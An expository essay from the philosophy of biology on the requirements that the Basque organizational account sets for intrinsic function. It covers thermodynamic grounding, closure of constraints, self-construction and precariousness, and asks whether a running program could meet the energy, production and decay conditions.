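# Thermodynamic Grounding and Precariousness as Requirements for Intrinsic Function

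## What the requirement claims and where it came from

Philosophers of biology disagree about what gives a thing, such as a heart or a hammer, its function. One answer came largely from the University of the Basque Country, where Alvaro Moreno, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and later Matteo Mossio studied what sets living things apart from other physical systems. On this view, a part has a function in its own right only if it belongs to a system that depends on a continuing flow of energy, builds its own material parts, and would decay if its activity stopped. Living cells are the standard example. Enactivism, a school in cognitive science that explains mind through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies, has a similar idea.

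A heart pumps blood. Nobody gave it that function, and it would have the same function if no physiologist had ever looked at one. A hammer's function is to drive nails, but only because people make and use hammers for that purpose. A running program, meaning the executing process and its changing memory rather than the file on disk, is harder to classify. Programmers wrote it for their own purposes, so in that respect it is like the hammer. But many programs contain a garbage collector, a component that frees memory the program no longer uses. Without one, such a program may run out of memory and halt. The garbage collector seems to do for the program roughly what a kidney does for a body.

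An intrinsic function is one that a part has because of the system it belongs to, regardless of what any designer or user had in mind. The heart has one if anything does, and the hammer does not. Whether the garbage collector has one depends on what a system must be like for its parts to have intrinsic functions, and the Basque answer to that question draws on thermodynamics.

### Equilibrium, entropy and free energy

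A sealed flask of hot coffee left on a desk cools to room temperature. The coffee and the room are then at thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which there is no net flow of heat or matter. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state. Heat can be spread through a room in vastly more ways than it can be concentrated in a flask, so the even spread has higher entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so the coffee never reheats itself.

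Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Hot coffee in a cool room has some, because the difference in temperature could drive a small engine. Once the coffee cools to room temperature, it can no longer drive the engine, although its molecules still hold plenty of energy. For a process at constant temperature and pressure, as in a cell, the change in free energy is ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, where ΔH is the heat the process takes in, T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the change in the system's entropy. A process can run by itself only if ΔG is negative. Chemists call such processes exergonic and those with a positive ΔG endergonic.

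Much of what a cell must do is endergonic, and it happens because enzymes couple it to exergonic reactions. Making the amino acid glutamine from glutamate and ammonia requires about 14 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions. Splitting ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, releases about 30. An enzyme combines the two into a single reaction that releases about 16.

A system is far from equilibrium when a continuing flow of energy or matter holds it in a state that would run down if the flow stopped. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, contrasts such systems with rocks and atoms, which sit at the bottom of an energy well and need no supply of energy or matter to stay there. A mouse is far from equilibrium because it lasts only as long as it eats and breathes. It keeps its internal order by giving off heat and waste, so the total entropy of the mouse and its surroundings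 still rises.

### The definition of function

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) states most explicitly how function fits in. Its theory is meant to explain two features of claims about function. Saying that hearts are for pumping gives some explanation of why hearts are there. It also sets a standard, since a heart that pumps badly is doing badly at what it is supposed to do.

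Mossio and colleagues argue that existing theories of function fail in one of two ways. Selected-effect theories define a trait's function by its past, so hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped. Mossio and colleagues object that knowing an organ's function then tells us nothing about what it contributes to the animal now. Dispositional theories identify a function with a present contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Mossio and colleagues consider this definition too broad, because it includes accidental benefits and the parts of systems to which nobody would attribute functions.

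Their own proposal, the organizational account, puts the explanation into the present system. A trait T of a system S with organization O has a function if and only if:

- C1: T contributes to maintaining O.
- C2: O exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains T.
- C3: S is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

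The heart meets these conditions. Pumping moves nutrients and waste, which helps keep the organism alive; the organism grows and maintains the heart; and the organism has many other organs that do other things. So the heart exists partly because of what it does, and the organism's need for pumping sets the standard for whether a heart works well or badly. C1 does not require the part to be indispensable. An animal that goes blind may survive under a different "regime of self-maintenance", as Mossio and colleagues call it, but its eyes still had a function under the earlier one. C3 is meant to exclude systems such as flames, which help to sustain themselves but have no distinct parts with distinct jobs.

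In this literature, a constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes, as a pipe channels water. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for their production and upkeep. Under clauses C1 and C2, T is part of such a loop of dependence.

The three clauses don't mention energy. It enters through the phrase "self-maintaining system", which Mossio and colleagues explain using systems far from equilibrium that help maintain the flow they depend on. C2 explicitly mentions production. Decay enters through their remarks that a system that failed to behave in the right way would cease to exist, and that a cell must keep renewing its proteins because they break down quickly. One can therefore accept the three clauses and still disagree about how much thermodynamics they imply.

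In their 2009 paper, Mossio and colleagues restricted their account to biological traits and did not settle whether it applies to the hammer or the program. They thought it likely that the account would cover artefacts too, but left them for "a future enquiry".

### From autopoiesis to basic autonomy

The organizational account grew out of autopoiesis, or self-production, an older idea that involved much less physics. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that autopoiesis is what makes something alive. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, quote their definition, in which a living thing is a network of processes that produce components, and those components keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a concrete unit in space. A cell fits this definition well because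 its metabolism makes the membrane that holds the metabolism together.

The definition names no material and does not mention energy. Maturana and Varela meant it to be general. According to Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo's *Autonomy* (2007), Varela's 1979 book went further and defined a wider class of autonomous systems, whose processes depend on one another in a closed network but need not involve physical synthesis or destruction. This class includes nervous systems and potentially much else.

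*Metabolism and the problem of its universalization* (Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, 1999) observed that people tended to picture metabolism either as a closed network that produces components or as an apparatus for managing energy, and argued that neither works without the other. It defined metabolism as the self-maintenance of controls on the energy flows that a closed production network needs in order to exist physically. *A Universal Definition of Life* (Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, 2004) called the autopoietic definition "excessively abstract" because it describes the logic of living systems without giving thermodynamics a role. The paper credited Gail Fleischaker with having raised the point in 1988, and made a similar criticism of Robert Rosen's and Tibor Gánti's models of the minimal organism.

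The Basque group argues that energy changes the organization itself. A defender of autopoiesis could otherwise treat energy as a detail of physical realization, which a definition may leave out just as a definition of a triangle leaves out the ink. Suppose substance A turns into B, B into C, and C back into A. On paper, each member of the loop regenerates another and the network is closed. But free energy depends only on the state a substance is in, so the three changes in free energy must add up to zero and cannot all be negative. The loop cannot keep turning unless something outside drives it. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016), a thesis that Ruiz-Mirazo co-supervised, includes a test of this sort for abstract sets of reactions, which checks whether every step could run downhill in free energy.

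The energy that drives the system has to come from somewhere, so the system needs equipment to capture and direct it, and must make that equipment itself. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues list a membrane, which keeps concentrations up and controls what passes; energy carriers such as ATP; and catalysts, which set the pace of reactions. Shirt-Ediss explains that the membrane has to be partly permeable, because the cell would not differ from its surroundings if everything could cross it, and its contents would settle to equilibrium if nothing could. The circle of production therefore includes managing energy, which an abstract diagram of what produces what does not show.

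Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno called this richer organization basic autonomy. Barandiaran attributes the idea to their paper *Searching for the roots of autonomy* (2000) and paraphrases it as an open system far from equilibrium that adaptively generates constraints, both inside itself and at its border with the world, that modulate the flow of matter and energy it needs to maintain itself. The 2004 definition of an autonomous system is more chemical. It describes a far-from-equilibrium system that "constitutes and maintains itself" as an integrated unit by coupling endergonic to exergonic processes, both in its internal self-construction and in its exchanges with its environment. *Defining Life or Bringing Biology to Life* (Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, 2010) divides the same idea into self-construction and functional action on the environment. These papers also require a capacity for open-ended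 evolution for life, so basic autonomy was never meant as a full definition of it.

The argument addressed computers from early on. The 1999 paper concluded that "computational metabolisms" necessarily differ from real ones because their causal relations are of another type. The 2004 paper criticized computational models of life for tending to disregard energetics and robotics for neglecting self-construction, and recommended test-tube chemistry instead. In 2012 Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno stated outright that the energetic and material requirements rule out purely computational autonomous systems.

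That conclusion does not rest on a preference for the natural over the artificial. Moreno and colleagues wrote in 2008 that if people built a truly autonomous system, its being alive would matter more than its being man-made. Not everyone in the field accepts the material requirement. Froese and colleagues note that some authors insist on real physical or chemical systems, while others count a simulated entity as autonomous within its computational world.

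### The argument in steps

Put together from these writings, the case for the requirement runs like this.

1. A part has an intrinsic function only if what it does helps maintain a system that in turn produces and maintains that part.
2. A system maintains itself only if its existence depends on its own activity. If it would persist anyway, its parts have nothing to maintain.
3. A system's existence depends on its activity in this way only if it is far from equilibrium, existing only while energy flows through it. (The energy condition.)
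4. The maintenance is the system's own only if the system makes the material parts that channel this energy. Otherwise whoever makes those parts is doing the maintaining. (The production condition.)
5. Making parts counts as maintenance only if the parts and their organization would run down unless the system kept acting. (The decay condition.)
6. So a part has an intrinsic function only if it belongs to a system that meets the energy, production and decay conditions.

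A conclusion about software requires the further premise that a program running on stable hardware, which people build and repair, fails at step 4 or step 5.

A system can meet one of the three conditions without meeting the others. A water mill's turning meets the energy condition because it lasts only while the river flows, but the mill did not build its wheel, and the wheel will stand for years if the river dries up. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (2015) draws a related distinction when it describes living things as both "dissipative", meaning that they need an outside source of energy, and "delicate", meaning that the forces around them easily disrupt them, so they must avoid or repair damage.

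Premise 1 is the organizational account itself, so someone who prefers a selected-effects account can reject the argument there. Programmers keep garbage collectors because of what they do, and on some theories that history is enough to give them a function, without any thermodynamic condition. Premise 3 is easier to accept but excludes very little, because every running machine uses up free energy. The argument therefore depends mainly on the production and decay conditions.

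Premise 4 is hard to state precisely. No organism makes everything it uses; people, for example, have to get several amino acids from food. Clause C2 requires only "some constraints", and Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues likewise describe a system that starts producing some of the constraints crucial to its energy flow. Both leave open how many constraints are enough, and which ones. Premise 5 matters more than its place in the texts suggests. In a note, Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues argue that true self-maintenance has to be chemical because the components of such a system are not stable without continuous turnover. If the components were durable, this reason for requiring chemistry would no longer apply.

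Authors also differ over which condition matters most. For Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno it is control over energy, bound up with production. *A Matter of Time* (2026), an account of agency, emphasizes closure. On this account, an organism is open to flows of matter and energy that it does not produce alone, and it is distinctive because it regenerates the constraints on those flows. Enactivists include decay in the definition of autonomy. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (2019) cites a definition on which an autonomous system consists of processes that generate and sustain an identity "under precarious circumstances". Something is precarious in this sense if it would run down without the continuing activity of the system it belongs to. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) goes further and, following the philosophers Mark Bickhard and Ezequiel Di Paolo, derives norms themselves from thermodynamic precariousness.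 On this view, a program that could not run down would have nothing at stake, however much of itself it produced. On the closure view, the first question about a program is which of its own constraints it regenerates.

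## From an energy flow to a system that builds its own parts

Energy flows through many things that regenerate nothing, such as a hot stove or a river. If cells have parts with functions of their own and stoves do not, a cell must do something with its energy that a stove does not. To explain the difference, the Basque group and the writers it drew on begin with the physics that any steady flow obeys, then look at flames and other patterns that help to sustain themselves, and end with a short list of the equipment that a self-constructing system needs.

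### The entropy balance

Under the second law the entropy of an isolated system never falls, but cells and flames are not isolated. For a system that exchanges heat or matter with its surroundings, physicists split the change in entropy into two terms:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS

Here dₑS is the entropy that crosses the boundary along with heat and matter, and it may be positive or negative. dᵢS is the entropy created inside the system by processes such as friction, mixing or chemical reactions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if nothing irreversible happens.

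In a steady state, the system's overall condition stays the same while energy passes through it, so dS = 0 and dₑS = −dᵢS, which means the system exports entropy as fast as it produces it. An isolated system cannot export entropy, so its only steady state is equilibrium.

A thin layer of liquid lies between a lower plate at 310 kelvin and an upper plate at 300 kelvin, and 10 joules of heat pass through it every second. Heat Q entering at temperature T brings in entropy Q/T, so each second the layer gains 10/310, or 0.0323, joules per kelvin from below and loses 10/300, or 0.0333, at the top. The difference, about 0.001 joules per kelvin, is the entropy that heat conduction creates inside the layer each second.

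This balance rules out very little. A metal bar with one end in boiling water and the other in ice satisfies it while the water boils and the ice lasts. But the bar does nothing to keep its ends at different temperatures, and it will still exist after the ice melts.

### Convection cells and candle flames

A heated layer of liquid stops behaving like the bar once the heating is strong enough. At first it only conducts heat. A warm blob that drifts upwards is lighter than the liquid around it and tends to keep rising, but friction slows it down and it loses its warmth before it gets far. Which tendency wins depends on the Rayleigh number:

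Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ)

In this formula g is the strength of gravity, α is how much the liquid expands when it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference between bottom and top, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity and κ is how quickly heat spreads through the liquid. Between two solid plates, convection starts when Ra passes about 1,708. Because Ra is proportional to the cube of the depth, a layer twice as deep needs an eighth of the temperature difference to start convecting. Past the threshold, billions of molecules circulate together in regular Bénard cells, each turning the opposite way from its neighbours.

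Bénard cells are a standard example of what the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues called dissipative structures, ordered patterns that exist only while energy flows through them. Mossio and colleagues describe them as self-maintaining in a minimal sense. The moving molecules make up the cell, and the cell determines which way each molecule travels. The circulation also brings cool, dense liquid down to the hot plate, which maintains the density difference that drives the flow. But the cell does not control the heater, the plates or the depth of the dish. The experimenter sets all of these, and the cells disappear when the heater is off.

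A candle flame does more to sustain itself. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue and vaporizes the wax. The rising hot gas draws in fresh oxygen and carries away combustion products. But someone had to supply the wax and wick and light the candle, and the flame cannot replace the wax it burns.

In their 2009 paper, Mossio and colleagues say that both the flame and the convection cell have organizational closure, meaning a circular causal relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that make it up. They accept that we can legitimately explain the burning reactions partly by their effects, because those effects keep the reactions going, and that there is a standard for how the flame must behave, since otherwise it would go out. Yet they deny that any part of a flame has a function, because its many different molecules all contribute to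 the single pattern that keeps the burning going. A cell, in contrast, makes separate structures, such as a membrane and enzymes, that help to maintain it in different ways.

A flame helps maintain itself in at least three ways, by heating, vaporizing and ventilating, but this presumably doesn't count as differentiation because one structure does all three. Mossio and colleagues require distinct and localizable structures that the system itself has generated, and the obvious candidate, the wick, came from elsewhere. Their differentiation clause therefore already requires the system to produce some of its own structures. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues stated this requirement explicitly in 2004. They described dissipative structures as self-maintaining only in "its weakest sense", because something external harnesses the flow that keeps the pattern running. A stronger kind of self-maintenance begins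 when a system produces some of the constraints that control the flow.

### Work builds constraints, and constraints make work possible

Producing a constraint usually takes work, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman pointed out in 2000 that work also takes constraints. On the definition he adopted, work is energy released in a constrained way, so that it goes into a few kinds of motion instead of spreading out in all directions. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates this with a cannon. When the powder explodes, the barrel lets the gas expand in only one direction, so the gas does work on the ball. Without the barrel, which itself took work to make, the same explosion would mostly push air around.

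Kauffman called this mutual dependence the work-constraint cycle. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) says that constraints "often" need work, which allows for constraints like gravity that nobody had to build. A car engine completes only half of the cycle. Its cylinders direct burning gas against the pistons, but the resulting work doesn't build the cylinders.

Cells do complete it, as Kauffman describes in *The Adjacent Possible*, a talk published on the website Edge. A cell does work to build its membrane, which then affects which reactions take place. The cell also does work to link amino acids into an enzyme, which steers substances A and B towards forming C and D rather than other possible products. A molecule of D may then attach to a channel in the membrane and open it, letting in an ion that has further effects. Shirt-Ediss reports that Kauffman compared this spreading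 of work to a Rube Goldberg machine, a contraption in which a rolling ball tips a lever that pulls a string, and so on. Unlike such a machine, which a person has to set up again after every run, a cell rebuilds its own parts.

The circle may have several members. If A constrains a release of energy that builds B, B constrains one that builds C, and C constrains one that builds A, the three keep one another in existence. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* finds this arrangement in collectively autocatalytic sets, which are mixtures of molecules that speed up one another's formation. Suppose one peptide, a short chain of amino acids, helps join two fragments into a second peptide, which helps join two other fragments into the first. Each peptide then constrains the reaction that makes the other.

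A catalyst in such a set speeds up a reaction that could already run downhill in free energy, but it cannot drive an uphill one. A chemist or the environment must therefore supply fragments with enough free energy to join. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues accordingly treat autocatalytic networks as a stage on the way to basic autonomy. A network moves past this stage only if it couples its own uphill reactions to downhill ones.

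### Constraint, dependence and closure defined

Kauffman left the notion of a constraint fairly loose. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, tightened it by drawing on Robert Rosen's work. Rosen had argued that an organism makes all of its own efficient causes, meaning the things that do the making as opposed to the material they work on. Montévil and Mossio thought this was on the right track but too abstract to apply, since Rosen gave biologists little guidance on what to count as an efficient cause in a real cell. They proposed that constraints fill this role.

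Consider a process that turns A into B, and let τ be its time scale, the characteristic time that it takes. Then C is a constraint on the process at τ if and only if:

- The process turns out differently, as far as B is concerned, under the influence of C than without it.
- The features of C that make this difference stay unchanged through the process.

Both conditions must hold at the same τ. An enzyme meets them at the time scale of the reaction it speeds up. On a shorter scale it changes as it binds to the reacting molecules, but it returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. On a much longer scale it breaks down. Blood vessels likewise keep their shape while oxygen travels from the lungs to the tissues, although the body remodels them over longer periods.

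On this definition, a constraint contributes no energy or matter to the process, because losing either would change it. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which sets the blood moving. The energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat uses up, so the stores belong to the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its shape, muscle fibres and electrical wiring, which a beat leaves unchanged. Whether ATP is a constraint depends on which process is considered. A reaction that takes energy from ATP consumes it, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But over the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, the cell gets its ATP back, so Montévil and Mossio count ATP as a constraint on the transfer.

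Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to renew them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces the features that make the first a constraint. An enzyme depends in this way on messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, and on ribosomes, which link amino acids in the order the copy specifies. Making the enzyme doesn't use up either of them.

A set of constraints realizes closure if:

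- Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
- At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.
- The set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed.

"Directly" means, roughly, that no later step comes between the process that the one constraint channels and the finished feature of the other.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with a network of five constraints, C1 to C5, and Bich, in *Biological Organization*, describes how three of them form a closed loop. C2 channels the process that turns a raw material into C4, C4 channels the production of C3 from another material, and C3 channels the production of C2 from a third. If C4 disappears, nothing renews C3, and once C3 has worn out, nothing renews C2. C1 is outside the loop because it depends on another constraint but no other constraint depends on it. C5 is also outside, because it helps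 to produce another constraint but nothing in the network produces it. A closed system can therefore rely on things that it does not make, as every organism does.

Let τ2, τ3 and τ4 be the time scales on which C2, C3 and C4 act. C4 acts on the scale τ4, but C2 produces it on the scale τ2. If these scales were equal, C4 would be changing during the period in which it has to stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the other two links, so none of the differences τ4 − τ2, τ3 − τ4 and τ2 − τ3 is zero. Because they add up to zero, at least one must be positive and at least one negative. A closed system therefore always includes some constraint that acts faster than the system produces it and some constraint that acts more slowly than the system produces it.

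Most enzymes are of the fast kind, since they do their work in far less time than the cell takes to build them. Montévil and Mossio's example of the slow kind is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that affects how bone takes up minerals. Mineralization takes much longer than making the enzyme, so the body must keep producing the enzyme at a steady rate to hold its supply constant on the time scale of the bone.

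Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, replace the letters with real components. The cell assembles mRNA using DNA as a template, which leaves the DNA unchanged. The mRNA guides the assembly of amino acids into enzymes and is not used up in the process. Some of these enzymes repair damaged DNA. DNA, mRNA and repair enzymes are thus all constraints, and each depends on another of the three. On a larger scale, the small intestine breaks down food and absorbs the nutrients, and the blood vessels deliver them to every cell in the body, including those of the intestine and the vessels.

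The water cycle is also circular. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes evaporate to form clouds. But each stage turns into the next, so the rain does not act on the river while remaining rain. Montévil and Mossio describe the cycle as a chain of processes that runs under constraints, such as the ground and the sun, that the cycle did not produce.

By this standard, flames and convection cells are excluded at an earlier step than they were in 2009. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) groups candles, tornadoes and Bénard cells with the water cycle, as systems that realize a closure of processes but not necessarily a closure of constraints. Bich explains that hurricanes and whirlwinds fail the standard because they do not produce their own components and depend mostly on conditions outside them. In *What makes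 biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) thought closure outside biology highly unlikely, but called it controversial whether dissipative structures have some simpler kind of self-determination.

Some critics doubt the distinction between constraints and processes. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, constraints change over time like everything else, so they are processes too, and the whole system is better described as a network of processes that enable one another. Bich mentions a related worry from Cusimano and Sterner, who think that what counts as a constraint depends on what one is trying to explain. This seems only partly right, because whether catalysis alters an enzyme is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the investigator's interests. But investigators do choose which processes to put in the diagram,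 and Montévil and Mossio concede that a complete list of an organism's mutually dependent constraints is usually not available.

The requirement that dependence be direct is also weakly justified. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, so that each depends on the rest for food. They suppose that the dependence on the hunters is indirect, because cooking comes in between, and that the group therefore does not count as a single closed system. They say they offer no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence, and only suggest that anything looser would be incompatible with the tight coordination found in organisms. The boundary between one self-maintaining system and a team of cooperating systems is therefore partly stipulated.

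### What the smallest self-constructing system needs

The definition of closure does not specify what the constraints are. In 2004, Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues asked which constraints a chemical network would need to build and maintain itself. They argued that a network enclosed in a membrane it produces faces three problems. Water may rush in and burst the membrane, reactions have to happen in the right places at the right times, and energy has to get from the reactions that release it to those that need it. Their minimal solution consists of a semipermeable membrane, a set of catalysts and at least two energy currencies, which are substances or gradients that store energy from one process and release it in another.

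Without a membrane, the network's products drift away and become too dilute to react. If the membrane let only water through, the molecules trapped inside would draw in too much water by osmosis. The membrane therefore has to let selected substances in and out. Animal cells rely on the sodium-potassium pump, a protein that uses ATP to push sodium out and bring potassium in, each against its gradient. Ouabain, a plant poison that blocks the pump, makes cells swell.

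Without catalysts, most of the reactions would still be possible, but Montévil and Mossio observe that some would take centuries. Others would run at the wrong speed relative to the rest, so one substance would pile up while another ran out. Some catalysts also carry substances across the membrane.

Without energy currencies, an uphill reaction could occur only where and when a suitable downhill one was happening beside it. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues call for one currency that dissolves in water, such as ATP or the simpler molecule pyrophosphate, and one that drives transport, such as a difference in proton concentration across a membrane. The poison dinitrophenol breaks the link between the two. It lets protons leak through the membranes of mitochondria, where animal cells make most of their ATP, so the difference in concentration collapses. The cell then burns fuel faster but makes much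 less ATP, and most of the energy escapes as heat.

The three kinds of component also need one another. A proton gradient can exist only across a membrane, for instance, and the sodium-potassium pump is a catalyst that sits in a membrane and runs on an energy currency. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues use the term "minimal autonomous system" only when all three are present and suitably connected. *Basic Autonomy as a Fundamental Step in the Synthesis of Life* (2004) calls the result self-construction rather than Maturana and Varela's "self-production". Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues wrote in 2010 that organisms must modify their own boundary conditions to stay far from equilibrium, whereas the experimenter fixes the boundary conditions of a Bénard convection cell.

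The evidence from poisons comes from modern cells, which have thousands of components. It shows that the three problems are real, but not that these are the only possible solutions. The list is a theoretical proposal, based on reasoning about the problems a self-constructing network would face.

Bich argues that a complete set of mutually dependent constraints is not enough, because an organism must also control when each one operates. The photosynthetic bacterium *Synechococcus* harvests light and converts nitrogen from the air into a usable form. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which is toxic to the enzyme that converts the nitrogen, so the bacterium does one by day and the other by night. If it did both at once, it would damage itself, even though each constraint would still be produced by another. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues partly account for this by including regulation among the roles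 of their catalysts.

### How quickly living bodies replace their parts

Self-construction involves surprisingly large quantities. Suppose a person uses 8,000 kilojoules of food energy a day and captures about 40 per cent of it in ATP. Making a mole of ATP takes roughly 50 kilojoules in the conditions inside a cell, compared with about 30 under standard conditions, so the person makes about 64 moles a day. At 507 grams a mole, that is some 32 kilograms. The body contains only about 100 grams of ATP at any moment, so it breaks down and remakes the average molecule about 300 times a day, or once every five minutes. These figures are rough and vary with body size and activity, but on any reasonable estimate the body holds far less ATP than it makes in a day. Cyanide, which blocks the main route by which cells make ATP, can kill within minutes.

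Proteins last longer, but Bich explains that they lose their shape when temperature or acidity changes, that they break down spontaneously, and that cells take apart the ones they no longer need and reuse the pieces. Their lifetimes vary widely. Ornithine decarboxylase, an enzyme involved in cell growth, has a half-life of well under an hour in mammalian cells, while haemoglobin generally lasts as long as the red blood cell that contains it, around four months. Whole cells are replaced too, and those lining the small intestine live for a few days, according to the 2016 paper by Mossio and colleagues.

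Even DNA, the obvious candidate for a part that lasts without renewal, decays. The same paper cites an estimate that DNA on its own has a half-life of 521 years. The estimate comes from ancient bones, and the rate of decay depends heavily on temperature and strand length. Still, Mossio and colleagues reasonably conclude that DNA's stability over much longer periods depends on the organization it belongs to. Lineages of organisms have preserved some DNA sequences for vastly longer than 521 years, which was possible only because cells kept copying and repairing them. Over a single lifetime, however, the need for renewal is much less obvious, and some parts of the body hardly turn over at all.

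### Whether the argument calls for matter or for chemistry

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno hold that one cannot separate the pattern of relations in a self-constructing system from its energetics, because the system must also build the equipment that manages its energy. A diagram showing only which component produces which would not explain why a cell needs an ion pump.

This is a good reason to include energy in the diagram, but it doesn't show that such a diagram is impossible. One can write the change in free energy next to every arrow, as Shirt-Ediss's test of reaction sets in effect does. The result is still a pattern of relations that physically very different systems might fit. By itself, the argument shows that an adequate description must mention free energy, and that any system fitting the description must have real free energy available, as every working machine does.

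*The Kinetic Basis of Self-Organized Pattern Formation* (2014) presents a computer model, designed with Kauffman's cycle in mind, that keeps the form of the cycle but drops the physics. The model consists of abstract units called kinetic automata. Exchanges between the units play the part of work, relations inside each unit play the part of constraints, and each gives rise to the other. But an exchange between automata doesn't release energy, and forming a new relation requires no free energy for the exchange to supply. The pattern can therefore be separated from the physics after all, provided that "work" and "constraint" no longer have their physical meanings.

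The disagreement over whether closure requires matter comes down to definitions. Montévil and Mossio define a constraint only as an entity that influences a process and stays unchanged, which could apply to many things. Bich's version requires "a material structure". If work is a constrained release of energy, and closure means that such work builds the constraints, then only a physical system can have closure. But this conclusion follows from the definitions, so someone who prefers the broader ones is not making a logical error. The Basque group can still defend its choice by arguing that functions are supposed to explain why a part exists. A heart exists because an organism used energy and material to grow it, and an account that left out this production would not explain why the heart exists. This is a strong reason to require physical construction in living things, but it does not settle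 what else could count as construction.

The case for chemistry in particular is weaker. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues claim that a system can produce its own crucial constraints only if it is chemical, because systems that merely move matter around cannot generate a large enough variety of constraining mechanisms. The comparison with convection partly supports them, since a heated liquid produces one kind of pattern, whereas a few types of amino acid can form an immense number of different enzymes. But their claim generalizes from known systems, and it would fail if someone found another medium with enough variety. *Life as Plasmas* applies the notion of autonomy to plasmas, which are gases of electrically charged particles. Its definition of closure requires internal processes that reinforce one another so that the system actively maintains the conditions of its own persistence. The definition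 does not mention molecules, so it does not exclude plasmas, whether or not any plasma meets it.

Chemical parts are also fragile, which is one reason Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues gave for requiring chemistry. Work and constraints alone don't guarantee fragility. The cannon's barrel, for example, is a constraint that had to be made only once.

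## Precariousness: decay unless the system keeps acting

A cell's membrane lasts only while the cell keeps supplying it with new material and pumping ions across it, whereas a cannon's barrel remains a barrel whether or not anyone fires it. Enactivists call the membrane precarious, meaning that it would decay without the continuing activity of the system it belongs to. The decay condition requires this property, so what satisfies it depends on what counts as decay and how quickly the decay has to happen.

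### Need, self-maintenance and precarious processes

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea an influential early form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism stays the same organism while constantly exchanging its matter. It persists as a form that it has to maintain, and it coincides with its matter only when it is dead. Jonas called this relation to matter a "needful freedom" because the organism doesn't depend on any particular matter but can never stop needing more.

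Enactivists took the idea of precariousness from Jonas. *Irruption Theory*, which sets out their view of motivated activity, quotes a passage saying that for a living thing "there is always the possibility, and final certainty, of death." *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) concludes that life is not essentially about stability, because non-living matter has a permanence that no organism can reach.

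In 2000, the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard drew a related distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. *Life as Plasmas* explains that a candle flame has only the simple kind because it cannot change what it does to find better conditions, while a bacterium has the recursive kind because it can switch between activities as its surroundings change. *E. coli*, for example, swims in fairly straight runs broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar is rising, so on average it drifts towards the sugar.

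Bickhard's distinction is about what a system can do when conditions worsen, and it doesn't settle whether the system's parts need upkeep. A robotic vacuum cleaner also changes its behaviour when its battery runs low, by driving back to the charger. If it fails to get there, it stays intact, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough falls apart.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist, made decay part of the definition of autonomy. Varela had defined autonomous systems by their operational closure, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, explain how an observer could test for it. A scientist intervenes in some processes and watches what happens to others. Changing a thermostat's setting alters a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner stops the temperature from being regulated at all, so the air conditioner's running is an enabling condition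 of the regulation. The scientist draws an arrow from one process to another whenever the first enables the second. A set of processes is operationally closed if each receives an arrow from another member and sends one to another member. A cell's membrane and metabolism form such a set.

Closure in this sense is too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by a fixed rule. If every square stays in an equilibrium state because its neighbours do, the squares form a closed network in which nothing happens. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require the network to be precarious, meaning that a process in it will stop or run down if the network no longer enables it.

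Precariousness doesn't follow from closure, because a process can have more than one source of support. In a compost heap, microbes give off heat, and the heat keeps the microbes active. Outdoors in winter, the heap cools if the microbes die. In a room kept at 55 degrees, it stays hot without them, so its warmth isn't precarious there, although the microbes still heat it. Whether a process is precarious therefore depends on the circumstances. These have to be held fixed when we ask whether the process would continue without the system's support, since almost anything can continue if somebody steps in. A donor heart can go on beating outside the body when a machine pumps warm blood through it, but this doesn't show that hearts can do without bodies, because the machine is a new source of support.

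For Di Paolo, precariousness is part of what life is. He writes in a note to *Extended Life* (2008) that without it there would be only "indifferent permanence". Di Paolo and Thompson say that each process in an autonomous system tends to stop and that the other processes prevent this. The system is always "buying time" against the tendencies of its own parts.

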